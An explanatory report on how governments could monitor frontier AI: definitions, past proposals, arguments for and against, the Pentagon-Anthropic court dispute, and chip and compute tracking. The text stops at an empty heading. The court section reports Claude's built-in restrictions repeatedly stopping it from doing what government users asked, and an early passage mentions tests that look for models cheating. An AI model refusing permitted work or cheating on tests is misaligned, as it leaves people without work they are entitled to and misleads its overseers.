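# Government monitoring of advanced AI: what can be monitored, what it requires, and why it stalls

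## What it means to monitor advanced AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, summarise contracts, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little direction. The companies that train such models are called frontier developers. Almost everything a government might want to know about a frontier model (what it can do, how it was built, where it has gone wrong) starts out with these companies. Governments get some of this information through monitoring, in which officials, or people working for them, repeatedly gather and interpret information about AI systems and their developers so that someone can act on it.

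There are few frontier developers. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All five signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that President Trump published on September 29, 2026. Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train many AI models, was the sixth signatory, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #83* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI. Trump signed an order the same day telling the federal government to use the new term instead of the old one, according to the Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump Announces Creation of ‘Super Intelligence Task Force’*. Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Z.ai, which publish models that anyone can download.

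### From training run to release

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how a computer turns an input into an output. Training means finding good values for those weights. Thousands of specialised chips adjust them little by little until the model predicts well what comes next in an enormous body of text, code and images. In a further round, called reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt problems and tasks and rewards it for success, which turns a text predictor into something that can do a job. Developers don't program the resulting abilities directly, so even they have to test a model to find out what it can do.

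Staff, and sometimes outsiders, test the model during and after training. They give it tasks such as breaking into a practice computer network, and they look for unwanted behavior such as cheating on the test.

The company often then uses the model internally, whether or not it ever releases it. This is called internal deployment. Engineers have the model write code or run experiments. No customer sees this work, and an outsider may not know that the model exists. Things can already go wrong at this stage. NIST, the US standards agency, lists on its website a publication on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

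Most American frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so they can change or withdraw a model after release. Other companies publish the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and no one can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Developers also keep updating the models they host, so a test result from March may not describe the model in use in June.

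### Collect, interpret, pass on

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) gives the usual definition of monitoring, "the process of operationalizing measurement over time". Measurement here means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something. This definition omits who receives the information, although the rest of the paper emphasizes it. A fuller definition of monitoring is collecting information, interpreting it, and passing it to someone who can act on it.

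Car safety involves all of them. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story by Garance Burke published by ABC News, describes how the US road safety agency drives cars with dummies inside into walls. Government researchers analyse the data, and the agency then shares the results with the public and sets national standards.

A government monitoring AI might collect test scores, notices of planned training runs, or reports of incidents in which an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm. Interpreting this information takes people who can judge whether a higher score reflects a real jump in ability or an easier test. The power to act on it may lie with a minister, a regulator, a legislature or, in an emergency, whoever runs the network under attack.

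Four public bodies matter most in what follows. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models. Since autumn 2026, its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models and studies oversight. The Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) is a White House task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. It must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its launch on October 4, 2026, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

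### What monitoring is not

People use "monitoring" loosely for several other kinds of oversight. Suppose a new model turns out to be good at breaking into computer systems.

An evaluation tests what the model can do or tends to do. For example, a team gives it a practice network and counts how often it breaks into it. An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims and practices against a standard. If the company promised to offer the model only to vetted customers, an auditor checks whether it kept the promise. Supervision is continuous oversight by officials who may demand information and use their own judgement. A supervisor could ask for the customer list and decide that the vetting is too weak, even if no rule sets how strict it must be. Under licensing, the company would need approval before training or releasing the model. Enforcement is an authority's response to a broken rule,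 such as a fine or an order to withdraw the model.

Monitoring can inform all of these, but it can also exist without them. For example, a government could track the hacking skills of every major model without having the power to stop a release.

The White House has blurred the terms. Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (December 6, 2026) that the companies in the accord had agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. An auditor whom a company chooses and pays may do careful work, but that work becomes government monitoring only if the checks recur and the findings reach an official who can use them. A month before Stan's report, according to ABC News, the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies were carrying out the accord.

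### Three borderline cases

A company's own safety report is useful, but it isn't monitoring, because the company decides what goes in. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, its hardware, the amount of computing used in training and how the company had put together the data. OpenAI cited competition and safety. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, uses this example. The institute granted that a company can have good reasons to withhold such information, but objected to leaving the choice to the company. A government office would be monitoring if it read every developer's reports, put them into comparable form and told ministers what had changed.

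An evaluation is a government's test of one model at one moment, such as CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Whittlestone and Clark made the same distinction between one-time tests and continuous monitoring, using older examples. In 2018, a project called Gender Shades showed that commercial face-analysis systems worked less consistently for some genders and skin types than for others. In 2019, NIST tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found large disparities between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark called both of these periodic audits and asked for a continuous stream of results instead.

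Repeated testing can become a form of monitoring. NIST lists CAISI work on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and on GLM-5.3, which came out two months later. If the tests were comparable, the two results together give a rate of change, which a single test cannot. Testing of American developers' models depends on their consent. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces pre-release tests under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes such agreements as voluntary. A series of tests can therefore have gaps at important points if a developer declines to take part.

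**An agency receives reports that nobody reads.** This looks the most like monitoring, since there may be a legal duty to report, a form and a database, but it fails because the process stops at collection. Whittlestone and Clark anticipated a similar failure, in which a government funds a "measurement body" that is poorly connected to the rest of government and produces information no policy decision needs. They recommended starting from a question that a particular official already wants answered.

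It is less clear whether a government is monitoring AI when the information reaches only some of the people who could act on it. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. If that is right, the White House may still be monitoring frontier models, while Congress and the public see less than they did. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from November 24, still invites comments on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, but guidance on running tests does not give Congress and the public the results.

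### The 2021 proposal

In August 2021, Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark of Anthropic, then a new company, argued that developments in AI kept surprising governments. Face recognition had spread through private firms such as Clearview AI, deepfakes had arrived, and recommendation systems were radicalising people. Officials learned about each mostly by calling in experts after the fact. Yet governments already use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads. AI research also produces plenty of data, in published papers and in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems.

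They wanted governments to measure the behaviour of systems already in use, such as their bias, robustness in unfamiliar conditions and potential for misuse. They also wanted governments to track the progress of research: which fields were attracting papers, how fast scores were rising, and how much data and computing power the leading results used. Tracking several trends together would reveal more than tracking any one alone. For example, if AI tools for attacking computers were improving faster than tools for defending them, a government could fund defence before the gap hurt anyone.

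Whittlestone and Clark were happy for universities and contractors to do some of the work, but government had to set the aims and keep the core data. Partly this was about relevance. It was also about people, since a state that measures AI for itself ends up employing staff who understand it. They suggested starting with small pilot projects, eight in all:

- surveying whom AI datasets represent and whom they leave out, and paying to fill the gaps
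- keeping a national record of concrete harms
- using publication data to see where a country's research is strong or weak
- running competitions to measure progress, for instance in industrial robots
- funding better assessment methods in commercially important fields
- tracking the use of AI for particular job tasks
- tracking adoption sector by sector
- working out who controls the talent, computing power and data that progress depends on

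Most of this amounts to a modest statistics office for AI. According to a footnote, governments would study what was commercially available and would not seek more access to company information than an ordinary customer gets. Under that rule, officials could learn a lot about a chatbot on sale but almost nothing about a model still in training or in internal use. The paper does allow confidential exchanges between industry and government on security matters. The plan also relied heavily on companies continuing to publish their research, which seemed a safer assumption in 2021 than it did after GPT-4.

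The paper ends by predicting what would happen if governments did nothing. Companies would exploit the lack of oversight, surprised politicians would write hurried laws, and private interests would fund their own monitoring to serve commercial ends. The auditors promised for December 2026 fit the last prediction in one respect, since the companies are to hire them, but that doesn't show whether their work will serve the companies' interests.

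### The 2023 follow-up

Two years later, the Ada Lovelace Institute applied the 2021 definitions to the British government. It sorted what could be measured into five kinds: inputs to AI systems, such as computing power; facts about the model and its data; the developer's processes, including tests; outputs and outcomes, such as user numbers and recorded accidents; and side effects on others, such as pollution or lost privacy.

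The institute also looked at who was already monitoring AI. It found annual surveys by venture capitalists and by Stanford University, a volunteer-run database of AI accidents, a forecasting website, and a catalogue of more than 500 models from the research group Epoch. All had weaknesses, and Epoch's is the most instructive. Its researchers depended on what developers chose to publish, so they would miss unreleased models and always lag behind development. A government can get more information because it can promise developers confidentiality and, if that fails, compel disclosure. The institute suggested a legal duty to disclose information about systems above some threshold of risk, which went well beyond the 2021 footnote.

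The institute also saw a problem with what it called foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build their products on. If the regulators of medicine, finance and policing each questioned the same developer about the same model, they would duplicate one another's work and might make conflicting demands. The institute proposed a central body that would deal with developers directly and share what it learned.

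The institute proposed fewer and more specific pilots than those of 2021. It recommended that the government set up a public repository of AI harms, drawing on incidents that regulators knew about but the press did not. It also recommended compiling figures on the use of computing power from sources such as financial reports, import duties and export controls, and asking developers to tell the government when they planned a large training run. A survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society showed some support for disclosure, with 96% agreeing that leading developers should report safety incidents and near misses to the appropriate state bodies. But agreeing in a survey does not commit developers to report, and giving notice of training runs would still be voluntary.

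Since then, concern has shifted from AI systems across the economy to a handful of frontier developers, especially their unreleased models. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles. It argues that a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew about it.

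## The argument for government monitoring and the objections to it

The argument for monitoring has four premises:

1. Governments may need to act on risks from advanced AI.
2. Acting in time requires information that governments lack.
3. Developers will not reliably supply this information unasked.
4. A public body can gather and use it at an acceptable cost.

Accepting all four premises doesn't commit anyone to licensing or banning models. The action in premise 1 could be as mild as telling hospitals to update their software before a new model makes an old flaw easy to exploit.

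### Keeping the option to act

Premise 1 only claims that governments *may* need to act, so someone who thinks the risks are probably small can still accept it. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, builds on this in *The Closing Window*, arguing that governments should preserve the option to restrain AI development even if they don't want to use it now. Major governments would then still be able to restrict further development enough if they came to see it as unacceptably risky.

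Barnett recommends acting early, mainly because some developments are nearly impossible to reverse. If a developer trains a dangerous model and then agrees to delete it, no one yet knows how to prove to an outsider that every copy is gone, since training leaves many copies of the weights on many chips. Another reason to act early is that nobody can tell in advance which model will be dangerous. Preparation that turns out to be unnecessary wastes some money, but without it a government may be unable to act when it needs to.

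But this reasoning can justify almost any precaution if the danger is large and uncertain enough, so a lot depends on the cost. Barnett calls the costs of his proposals relatively small but gives no estimate, and they would vary greatly. Sending officials test results that a company already has costs little. Barnett also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips. They would have to rent computing power from large data centres instead, which could cost them a good deal more. The option argument is much stronger for reporting than for restrictions like this one.

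### Two governments and one dangerous model

Imagine that a developer tells two governments on the same morning that its new, unreleased model can break into the control systems of water utilities with no human help. One government has monitored frontier developers for two years, while the other has never done so.

Officials in the first government look up how earlier models did on the same hacking tests and see that the ability appeared suddenly this spring. Rival developers have usually matched such scores about five months later, so the utilities have roughly that long to repair their systems, even if this developer never releases its model. Incident reports show which utilities have already had trouble with AI-assisted attacks. The officials also know which engineers at the company to call.

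The second government has to start with the developer's account. It can hire experts, though many of the people who understand the model work for the developer or its competitors. It can test the model within a few weeks and partly reconstruct the trend by testing older ones. It can't recover incidents that no one wrote down, and it will struggle to find out how the company's staff used the model last winter. Because it doesn't know how much time it has, it might ban a model that vetted customers could have used safely, or it might still be waiting for better evidence when someone attacks a water plant.

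Monitoring can therefore prevent needless restrictions as well as late ones. But the example assumes that the first government's records are good. Barnett warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities, and that it is hard to turn a score into a level of risk. A government with two years of misleading scores might be more confident than the other government but no better prepared. This is a weakness in premise 2, and running more of the same tests wouldn't fix it. Other sources of information would help, and Barnett suggests interviews with developers' staff, protection for whistleblowers, and inspectors who work at the company permanently. For example, an engineer who saw a model break into a real network could report it even if the benchmarks had missed that ability.

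### What a laboratory test misses

The Trump administration announced that it intended to test frontier models before their release. The research institute Data & Society responded in *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight*. It called government oversight long overdue but objected that one laboratory test of a few models would leave out most of the chain from development to everyday use. It also wanted audits, assessments of how deployed systems affect people, and privacy protections. It cited a report in which CAISI, the body due to run the tests, had called monitoring after release crucial.

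Hiring is a good example of the problem. Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, and it marks down everyone with a gap in their work history. A test before release would probably miss this, because the harm depends on the employer's instructions and on whether a person reviews the ranking. The model might also be a cheap, older one that no government would call frontier. On the other hand, officials who monitored only hiring would miss an unreleased model that can attack water utilities.

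Data & Society's criticism bears on premise 2 because it changes which information governments need. It is an objection to the design of monitoring and an argument for doing more of it. Data & Society and Barnett would mainly disagree about how to spend a limited budget. Data & Society starts from harms already documented, most of which come from systems in use. Barnett worries about harms that haven't happened yet, so counting past harms can't show whose priorities are better.

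Data & Society's second complaint, which concerns premise 4, was about who would take part. Press reports described a working group on oversight with members only from government and industry, which would leave out independent researchers, labour representatives, consumer advocates and state regulators. A body that hears mainly from the companies it tests may come to see risks as they do, and may never hear about the rejected job applicants.

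### What developers leave out

Developers voluntarily publish safety reports, and several have agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. A critic of premise 3 could argue that this is enough, especially since companies have customers to reassure.

The premise, though, is about whether companies' disclosures are reliable. A company that chooses what to publish can leave out whatever would help its competitors or embarrass it, and the facts it most wants to withhold will often be the ones that matter most to a government. OpenAI admitted that its GPT-4 report had gaps, but another company might not admit to gaps in its own.

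Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, is a prominent sceptic of regulating AI development, but he wants compulsory disclosure. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a working paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, proposes requiring frontier developers in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents. A designated government body could see these records in confidence. Koonin adds that frontier models do things their builders don't fully understand, so even an honest company may lack the information to disclose. He wants public money for interpretability research, which studies what a model has learned and how it works inside, because companies invest too little in findings that benefit everyone.

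### Koonin's critique

Koonin objects to attempts to control how capable AI becomes around the world. He thinks governments can regulate the *use* of AI, in lending or medicine for example, and notes that they already do. He gives three reasons why they can't regulate its development.

One objection is that monitoring AI is hard to verify. A nuclear weapons programme needs enrichment plants and uranium, which inspectors can look for. Biological weapons are harder to detect, though companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. According to Koonin, inspectors have nothing comparable for AI. From the outside, a data centre training a model looks like one forecasting the weather, and anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in seconds.

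Another is self-interest. Countries tend to keep agreements that require little sacrifice and abandon those that require a lot, as Koonin thinks they have done with climate agreements. Advanced AI also brings military advantages, so countries would be more tempted to cheat. Finally, AI is too useful for restraint to stay popular. Restricting it could deprive people of benefits such as better cancer diagnosis, while giving up nuclear weapons involved no such loss.

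He also doubts the popular comparison with bank supervision, in which examiners stay in regular contact with a bank and see its confidential records. A bank must accept supervision because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, but an AI company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its weights.

Koonin probably overstates the verification problem. He writes that a bedroom can be a laboratory, which is fair for someone adapting a published model. But Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

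Even if Koonin is right on every point, his critique weakens premise 1 because it leaves a government with fewer ways to respond to a dangerous model. It doesn't show that the government is better off ignorant. His alternative to restraint is to strengthen defences, for instance by protecting critical infrastructure against AI attacks. A government that can't stop a dangerous model from appearing somewhere has even more use for five months' warning. He can therefore reject approval before release and still want developers to open their records.

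Koonin raises one worry about monitoring itself in a footnote, which is that documentation rules that sound simple can turn into "compliance theater", producing a lot of paperwork but no useful information. That would undermine premise 4, since companies would bear the cost and officials would learn little. This is a reason to ask for fewer documents and to make sure someone reads them.

### A target for spies

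A body that collects the secrets of several developers gives a foreign intelligence service one place to steal them all. Its files might show which unreleased model is best at hacking, or how to get around a model's safeguards. Model weights would be even more valuable to steal. By Barnett's figures, the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

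This objection also counts against premise 4, because the risk of theft is a drawback of monitoring, but the size of that risk depends on what the body keeps. Under Koonin's proposal, the company would keep the records and officials would have access to them. Testers could work on the developer's computers so that the weights never leave. The body's notes and conclusions would still be worth stealing, and no design removes that risk entirely.

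The US government and at least one developer already have some experience handling secrets together. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that a Pentagon security agency cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret projects after vetting it for 18 months. That arrangement lets a company work with the government's secrets, whereas monitoring would require the government to work with a company's secrets.

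### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The same court order describes a dispute that shows why people fear giving governments more power over AI companies. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a person deciding. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

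On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which shuts a company out of government work on national security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work.

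The Pentagon made two designations under two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo, which officials wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. By the time Lin ruled, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic kept secret access to Claude, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also thought it odd that the government had threatened to compel Anthropic's services and kept negotiating with it while calling it a likely saboteur. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

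A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. Anthropic builds restrictions into the model that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. In a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas did not think the designation punished Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, but the Pentagon still included it in a $200 million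 contract in July 2025 and acted against it only after the negotiations failed.

The statute covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. Much depends on whether a supplier manipulates its product by openly restricting it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that the law doesn't reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On the government's side, Thayer (2026) had argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, after Lin's decision, that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military whenever it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical technology. That is a serious concern even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage.

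The two rulings only partly conflict. They concern different statutes, and the appeals court was judging Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, a narrower measure than the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. A failed contract negotiation can explain why a customer stops buying, but it does much less to explain the wider ban. The courts do conflict on the First Amendment, where they interpreted much the same events in opposite ways. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request.

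Whoever is right, the Pentagon did all this as a customer. It needed no monitoring power, test results or incident reports. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) cites Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, who lists other ways the administration already steers AI companies, including trade restrictions, immigration controls and stakes in private firms. Abolishing CAISI would leave all of these in place. Better monitoring might even have helped settle the dispute. If neutral testers had recorded how often Claude and its rivals refused military tasks, the courts would have had more evidence than a short memo and a few incidents.

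Monitoring would still add to the government's power. Officials could burden a critic with excessive requests for documents or leak an embarrassing test result. They could also worsen the problem described in premise 3. During the negotiations, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon by email that Claude wasn't safe for lethal autonomous warfare, based on the company's training and testing. Developers who expect punishment after a conversation like that will volunteer less information.

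A legislature could reduce some of this risk by separating the monitoring body from the agencies that buy AI, making it ask every developer for the same information, and requiring written reasons that a court can review. Informal reports, like those the White House reportedly sought from CAISI's staff, leave a court little to examine. But courts are cautious about national security. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case, and according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it was reluctant to override the Pentagon during an active war. The officials who might abuse a monitoring body's information would also influence whether its safeguards hold. The risk of abuse is therefore an objection even to well-designed monitoring, and its strength depends on which government would do the monitoring.

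## Monitoring chips and computing power

Chips are physical objects that someone has to make, ship, install, power and cool, whereas a model is a file. Officials can therefore use hardware to identify who might be training a frontier model before questioning any developer. Koonin's complaint that AI inspectors have nothing like uranium to look for is weakest when applied to chips. However, a chip count shows only who has the means to train a powerful model, not what the model can do.

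### Few makers and large buildings

The chips are mostly GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the steps in their supply chain that depend on very few companies. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging of those chips with memory, which three firms make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI supply chain, where many steps have one to three manufacturers, with nuclear technology, where each of the dual-use goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59.

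Finished chips are also easy to count. Using public information, the research group Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a small share of the total, but anyone who could gather those chips in one place would have at least ten times as many as a frontier training run needs.

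Knowing who owns a chip isn't enough to know which building it is in. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips, partly because it includes only sites researchers could verify from public sources. The biggest sites are easy to spot. About 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power) draw 10 megawatts and need cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of that size. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

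Koopmanschap and Barten admit that the 10-megawatt figure rests on one small analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure applies only if nobody is hiding anything, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a secret site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s.

### From the factory to the customer

A government could follow a chip from production to sale, then check where it is, who rents it and what it computes. Each step brings officials closer to what they want to know, but most are harder to carry out than the one before.

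At the production stage, the main proposal is a registry. Each chip would get a unique number at the factory, and the registry would record every later owner. Belfield suggests backing this up with random audits.

Sales are already partly visible, since makers and distributors know whom they sold to. Through export licensing, the US government gets some of this information. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on November 19, 2026, and extended licensing of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Buyers headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption, but the exporter must report those sales, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in selected shipments that they thought might end up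 in China, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. These devices can help build a criminal case, but tracking selected shipments won't produce a count of the world's chips.

GPS is little use for locating a chip inside a data centre, because the signals are too weak to get through the walls and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the alternative, in which a server at a known location sends the chip a message, or "ping", and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

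Suppose a server in Singapore gets the reply after four milliseconds. Light travels 1,200 kilometres in that time, and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away and can't be on the Chinese mainland. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. Real networks are slower than light, so a chip can seem farther away than it is, but a smuggler can't make a distant chip seem close without copying its secret key to a device near the server.

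*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that a software-only system for verifying chip locations would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects a "non-trivial" cost, but its preferred system also includes physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET thinks the system would produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that location checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. It proposes that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

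Nvidia already has a tool like this, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the tool's records feed into BIS audits, and it covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a percent of the chips in Epoch's count. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. Three days later, its chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang, 2026).

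The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes Foster's account easier to believe.

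The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that "periodic" inspections could satisfy it. Owners who know when the inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand, so inspections need to be random or at very short notice. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the annual defence bill now includes language from the act, but the bill had not become law as of December 9.

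A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it or for what purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or might belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. A location ping would look the same in both cases.

To tell them apart, officials need to know who the cloud company's customers are. The November rule partly addresses this by requiring a data centre to have a licence to use advanced American chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop customers from getting around limits on shipments by renting chips in a third country. To comply, a cloud company must find out who ultimately owns its customers, and a monitoring body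 could use that information too. But the rule is about foreign access, so it gives officials no information about what an American developer does with chips in its own data centre.

### Seeing what the chips compute

To tell whether chips are training a model or running a finished one (inference), someone has to examine the workload. Training and inference leave different traces in the way chips compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that classification methods can currently tell them apart but may struggle as the two become more alike. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, since the model spends much of the time producing answers, as it would for a customer, before the developer adjusts its weights.

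Even a perfect classifier would reveal only that a training run is taking place. Inspectors could check a developer's declaration by rerunning parts of the declared training run. Belfield describes another proposal, in which an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work, which protects trade secrets but limits what the auditor can conclude.

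*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, July 2025) rates the readiness of the technology behind such methods. A "high" rating means that no technological hurdles remain, and a "low" rating means that no working prototype exists. The ratings exclude legal and political obstacles.

| Method | Readiness, July 2025 | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
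| Tracking shipments through makers and sellers | High | Partly in use, through export licences and hidden trackers |
| Inspecting data centres | High | Nvidia checks some customers' sites; routine inspection of all large sites is a proposal |
| Location checks with secure hardware | Low | Proposal, though Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is in use |
| Workload monitoring at the data centre | High | Proposal; classifiers can tell training from inference |
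| Workload monitoring built into chips | Low | Early design stage |

Current methods track who bought the chips and where they are. Governments still depend on developers' reports and on arithmetic to find out how large a training run was.

### Estimating the size of a training run

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. The usual estimate of the total is

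C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. When a model processes a token, it uses each weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many again, so the total is six per weight per token.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, about what leading models seemed to use in early 2025 according to Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Then

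C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, where the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties, but below the 10²⁶ used in US rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the US figure, and California kept it in a state law after President Trump revoked the order. Belfield puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much as GPT-2.

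Hardware gives a second estimate. If 10,000 chips each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, together they deliver 4 × 10¹⁸ per second and take 25 million seconds, or about 289 days, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. With 100,000 chips, it takes about 29 days. An H100 can theoretically do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the example assumes 40% of that rate.

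These numbers fit the satellite evidence fairly well for the American threshold. To reach it with H100s, a developer would need either a site large enough to spot from above or more than 289 days. But a thousand H100s can reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ in the same 289 days, in a building with as much cooling equipment as a supermarket. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so the building could be even smaller.

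Many models are "mixtures of experts" that use only some of their weights for each token, so the N in 6ND should count only those weights. The 6ND estimate also leaves out reinforcement learning, which developers have to add separately. An outsider who compares both estimates with a developer's report might catch a tenfold error but won't catch a 20% one.

### Barnett's regime

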